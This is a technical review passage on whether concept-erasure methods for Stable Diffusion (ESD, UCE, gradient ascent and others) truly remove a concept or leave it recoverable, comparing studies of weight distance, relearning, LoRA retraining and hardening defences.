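The earlier example of a complete redirection, with a relative change of 3.6%, refutes the second premise as a general rule. In that example, W0 is the 768 by 768 identity matrix, e is the embedding of "Van Gogh", and adding the edit (v* − e) eᵀ to W0 redirects e to the anchor's output v*. Both e and v* have length 1, and they are 60 degrees apart.

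After this edit, an input can still produce the original output e. The input 3e − 2v* has an overlap of 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 with e, so the edit adds 2(v* − e) to it, which gives exactly e. No word has this embedding, but someone searching the space of embeddings could find it.

The edit −e eᵀ instead sends "Van Gogh" to zero. It also has norm 1, so the relative change is again 3.6%, and it shifts the output of every other input by the same distance as before. But the new matrix cannot produce any output with a component along e, so this layer can no longer produce the old output for "Van Gogh".

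An edit that removes the concept can therefore be as close to the original model as one that leaves it reachable. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a small rotation of the projections changed the picture more than halving them did.

For some methods, where the weights changed is better evidence that the concept is still there than how little they changed. UCE edits only W_K and W_V, so the layers that turn a value into brushstrokes are unchanged and can very likely still produce the style. It is less certain that some input can make them do so, since UCE edits 32 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a single embedding would have to work for all of them.

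### Steering away from a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* studies the question experimentally and distinguishes two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model avoids generating the concept when a prompt names it but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept from any input, and a prompt for it produces something similar instead.

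The researchers tested the erasers from their earlier comparison, along with RECE, which repeats closed-form edits against embeddings that still produce the target. They searched for embeddings and words that bring the concept back. They also ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. In another test, they added extra random noise after each step and, from several runs, kept the image closest to the target. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept.

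| Method | Searched words | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| ESD-x | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| UCE | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |

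The half-finished pictures are the most informative test here. They already contain some of the concept, but all the erased models started from pictures made by the same original, so their results can be compared. The UCE models finished 62.1% of the pictures as the target, not far below the unedited model's 78.0%, while the gradient ascent models finished only 3.2% that way. UCE's image network can evidently still draw the concept once a picture has begun to show it. The gradient ascent models also drew unrelated concepts badly, so general damage explains part of their result, but probably not most of it.

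The noise test is harder to interpret. With an ordinary sampler that adds some randomness, the classifier already recognised the target in 13.0% of images from ESD-u, 20.4% from ESD-x and 16.9% from UCE. The paper also sketches a proof that noise gives the erased concept a positive probability, but the proof assumes that the model retains weak signals of the concept, which is the point in dispute. Random noise gives any image a positive probability, even in a model that never learned the concept.

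Asking the models to fill in a masked part of a picture did little to distinguish the erasure methods. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, probably because it also saw the unmasked part. When only the filled region was compared with the concept's name, ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent, the reverse of what the two categories predict.

The last test tracked how images generated from the target's name changed as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, whereas ESD produced more varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. Overall, ESD and UCE seem to avoid the concept, while gradient ascent seems to destroy it. The division is not absolute, according to the paper. For example, RECE and STEREO both resist words found by search well, but RECE completes many half-generated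 images of the target, and STEREO does so once the original model has run 10 denoising steps.

In the earlier comparison, the more thorough erasers also did more damage to unrelated concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a lower bound on this trade-off from the overlap between the target and other concepts inside the model. It estimates the overlap as the share of the target's samples that have a sample of some neighbouring concept within the typical distance between the target's own samples. With no overlap, one could in principle erase the target without harming anything else.

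Overlap between concepts also makes it less clear that the erased concept is still there. A model that can paint swirling skies for Munch and thick brushstrokes for other painters has much of what Van Gogh's style needs, even if it was never trained on his work. Some of what a search finds in an erased model may be this general ability.

### Distance as a predictor of relearning

If the size of a weight change determined how much knowledge it removed, models further from their originals should be harder to retrain on what they had lost. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found this pattern in small image classifiers. They made networks unlearn particular photographs, such as unusual ones from the "airplane" class. Because the networks were small, they could be compared with the ideal, a network trained from scratch without those photographs.

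After unlearning, the networks classified about 50% of the removed photographs correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained them further on only the photographs they were supposed to keep. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed photographs rose to nearly 100%. The network trained from scratch stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the recovered accuracy must have come from something left in the unlearned networks. This result depends on the removed photographs being unusual, because a network can classify typical ones correctly without having seen them.

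Siddiqui and colleagues found that a network's straight-line distance from the original and the linear mode connectivity between the two predicted how well it resisted relearning. More distant networks resisted better. When they added terms to the unlearning loss that pushed the weights away from the original, the networks became much more resistant. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, although the added terms also change which weights move. Cheng and Amiri also used linear connectivity to compare unlearning with retraining, and their results suggest that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently inside from retrained ones.

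Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that the place of the change matters more than its size. Random noise moves the weights a long way too, so a distance measure would rate a ruined model as robust. They worked with language models and devised a score, FRAG, for whether the change falls on the right weights. Take a weight w whose input has strength x_f on the text to forget and x_r on the text to keep. Its importance for each is

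F = |w| x_f / x_r and R = |w| x_r / x_f

(with a small constant in each denominator to avoid division by zero). If D lists the squared changes of all the weights, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

A high score means the change is concentrated on weights that matter for the forgotten text rather than on those that matter for the rest. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion weights, retrained on a mixture of forgotten and retained text. The last column shows the increase in a measure of how well the model reproduces the forgotten text.

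| Unlearning method | Distance from original | FRAG | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.700 |
| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.257 |
| FRP (the paper's own method) | 162.3 | 3.738 | 0.102 |

(A difference of two such cosines cannot exceed 1, so the published scores must have been rescaled, perhaps to percentages.)

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but the RMU model relearned three and a half times as much as the NPO model. Selective Pruning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO, and its model still relearned slightly more. Across 30 models that still worked properly, the amount relearned had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance. Without FRP, which prunes weights by the same principle that FRAG measures, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

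The 24 remaining models come from only four methods, so the evidence is narrower than it may seem from the count. FRAG is also much better at separating pruning from methods that change nearly every weight than at ranking those methods against each other. In the table, it ranks RMU above NPO, but NPO should be higher.

Neither study tests image generators. For a linear edit, though, one can work out how both findings could be right. Take the earlier two-dimensional embeddings, with the target at e = (1, 0) and a neighbouring concept at p = (0.6, 0.8). The smallest edit responds to inputs through the row (1, 0), so it moves the neighbour 60% as far as the target. Suppose that a user then trains the matrix on the neighbour alone until its output is back to normal. Under plain gradient descent, every step changes the row only along p, and it ends at

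(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The overlap with the target is now 0.64, so 36% of the erasure is lost, even though the user never trained on the target. If the concept's interpolation threshold is 0.7, the concept comes back.

The edit that protects the neighbour from the start uses the row (1, −0.75). The neighbour's output is already correct, so training on it changes nothing and the erasure remains intact. This edit is 25% larger than the other, so it moves the model farther from the original, but it is more robust because of where it acts rather than its size. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for language models: the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so training on retained text hardly changes weights that this text doesn't activate. They add that the protection weakens once the training data include forgotten text.

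*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proves an upper limit on how long relearning takes under gradient descent, assuming that the loss is strongly convex. The limit depends on the loss on the forgotten data and on the condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least.

A simple quadratic loss shows how much distance and the condition number can each affect relearning time. With condition number k, gradient descent takes at most about (k/2) ln(E/s) steps to reduce the excess loss from E to a target s. For k = 50, going from 1 to 0.01 takes at most about 115 steps. Doubling the distance from the weights that best fit the forgotten data quadruples the initial excess loss, but raises this limit only to about 150 steps. Doubling the condition number instead raises it to about 230. Real networks don't have convex losses, so this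 is at best a reason not to expect relearning time to grow in proportion to distance.

### A network with readable weights

Nobody can tell by looking at a large model's weights whether Van Gogh's style is there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks whose concepts can be read from their weights. Each network learns a logical formula made of clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and should output yes if any clause holds. Each clause stands for a concept, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it.

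They erased a clause in three ways: by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector, and by distillation, which trains another network to imitate the original on data without the target. They chose settings so that the network stopped recognising the target clause but still recognised the others. They then trained each network for up to 60 epochs and checked whether it could recognise the target at least 80% of the time. The distances are cosine distances between the original and erased encodings, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

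| Erasure | Distance from original | Recovered after training on the target | Recovered after training on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 100% | 0% |

Training on the target clause alone restored it within a median of 7 epochs after gradient ascent, 10 after task vectors and 17 after distillation. The distilled networks didn't recover the target clause even when trained on data containing all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks' new encoding leaves little room for another clause.

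In this experiment, the close models retained the concept and the distant one did not, as the argument from closeness would predict. But distance and loss of the concept go together here because of how the researchers made the models. The distant model was distilled, and it learned its encoding without the target. Shuffling the neurons of the original network could produce a model just as far away that would still recognise every clause.

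Kodama and colleagues also looked at how the target came back. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any disturbance undoes it, or training on the remaining clauses might push the weights back towards their old values because the clauses share features. For task vector erasure, they compared the weight change during retraining with the change from erasure. After training on unrelated clauses, 96% to 100% of the retraining change, measured by length, lay along the line of the erasure. They conclude that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

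I find this evidence suggestive but weaker than the percentages make it look. The measure covers only the few weights in a clause, and with four weights even a random direction would score about 42% on average. It also ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line, although the return of the target clause suggests that they moved back. The inputs in a clause all play the same role, so training tends to raise or lower their weights together, and almost any training would then follow the same line. The scores were nearly as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase, which also fits this explanation.

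### New LoRAs on six erased models

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* introduces CeFlune, which looks for layers whose activity changes when the prompt names the concept, then retrains those layers. Its researchers took six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with Van Gogh's style erased by a different method, and trained a new rank-4 LoRA on each for 100 steps. They kept the erased models' weights frozen and used Van Gogh pictures generated by the original model as training images.

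The table shows the percentage of images for which a classifier did not list Van Gogh among its ten most likely artists. The last column gives the share of the model's weights that each method involves. The weight shares come from erasing the concept of a parachute, so they may differ for Van Gogh, particularly for ESD, which has separate variants.

| Method | Suppressed before training | Suppressed after 100 steps | Weights involved (parachute) |
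|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 72.5% | 0.66% |
| CeFlune | 99.0% | 0% | 1.05% |
| ESD | 90.0% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 76.49% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 0.09% |
| SPM | 53.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 0.16% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 1.5% to 18.5% | 1.80% |

CeFlune started with the most complete erasure but lost it entirely; suppression had already fallen to 6.5% after 50 steps. The paper presents this loss as potentially useful when the reasons for an erasure no longer apply. UCE and SPM had not erased the style well initially, so their low final figures are little evidence of how durable their edits are.

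The paper gives no weight distances for these models, and nobody seems to have published them elsewhere, so the results can't show whether distance predicts the outcome. The share of weights involved does not predict it. AdvUnlearn and CeFlune each involve about 1% of the weights but ended at opposite extremes, while ESD involves about three quarters and ended near the bottom.

AdvUnlearn's resistance may come from the fact that it edits the text encoder. The 7.09 million weights listed for it match the size of one encoder layer. The new LoRAs were in the image network's attention layers, which receive the encoder's output. If the encoder now gives "Van Gogh" an embedding close to that of an ordinary painting, a LoRA in those layers has little information to distinguish the two. If so, the image network could still contain everything it learned about Van Gogh, and a LoRA in the text encoder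 might bring the style back much faster.

The experiment also lacks the comparison that made the classifier study informative. The training images showed Van Gogh's style, so the LoRA could have learned it from them. Showing that the erased weights contributed would require training the same LoRA on a generator that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work and finding that it learned the style more slowly. Without that comparison, the style's quick return could reflect either dormant knowledge or new learning.

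### Hardening an erased model

Training on images without the target avoids this problem, because the model cannot learn the missing concept from them. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained each model on a series of other concepts, starting with those closest in meaning to the target, and checked it at ten points numbered 0 to 9. They counted the target as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score was close to the original model's.

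They then repeated the test on hardened models. Their hardening method records the image network's activations for concepts that look like the target, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and finds the main directions of those activations. It then trains the model for another 100 steps (with the ESD loss for ESD models) and removes from every gradient the part that acts along those directions. The table shows the point at which the concept revived, with the highest classifier accuracy in brackets where the paper gives it.

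| Erased model | Revival without hardening | Revival with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | Point 6 (71.4%) | None (28.6%) |
| ESD-u, golf ball | Point 1 (75.0%) | Point 4 (40.0%) |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | None (19%) | None (14%) |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Point 4 (55.0%) | Point 4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | None (24%) | None (14%) |

The unhardened models directly support the argument's third claim in at least some cases. An ESD-u model that draws golf balls again after training on other things must have kept much of what it needed to draw them.

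These results are also evidence against using the amount of change to judge whether the concept is still there. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention modules, about 4% of the weights, yet it resisted this training better than ESD-u, which changes about 76%. Aladawi and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edited, so it can reverse the edit directly. In the embedding searches described earlier, however, ESD-u resisted better than ESD-x. The two variants can therefore be ranked by how much of the concept they retain only with respect to a particular method of recovering it.

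Hardening delayed or prevented revival in the two ESD-u models, though the Van Gogh result is just below the 30% threshold. The likely reason, as in the linear example, is that training on similar concepts does little to undo changes that those concepts don't activate. Hardening did not help ESD-x with the golf ball at any setting. It also cannot repair a failed erasure. One UCE model still drew golf balls in 80% of images before any further training, and this rose to 95% after training, with or without hardening.

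The projection restricts only the hardening steps, so anyone who trains the model afterwards can move the weights in any direction. Aladawi and colleagues write that the projection guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but their golf ball results contradict this.

Meta-Unlearning, another defence, simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to restore the target. Aladawi and colleagues report that it takes about two hours, compared with six minutes for their method, and that which of the two works better depends on the concept.

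All such defences alter only the erased checkpoint, so anyone who has the original weights can still generate the concept without retraining. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are public, so hardening can slow down only people who use the erased copy alone. It would offer more protection for a model whose developer had never released the unedited version.
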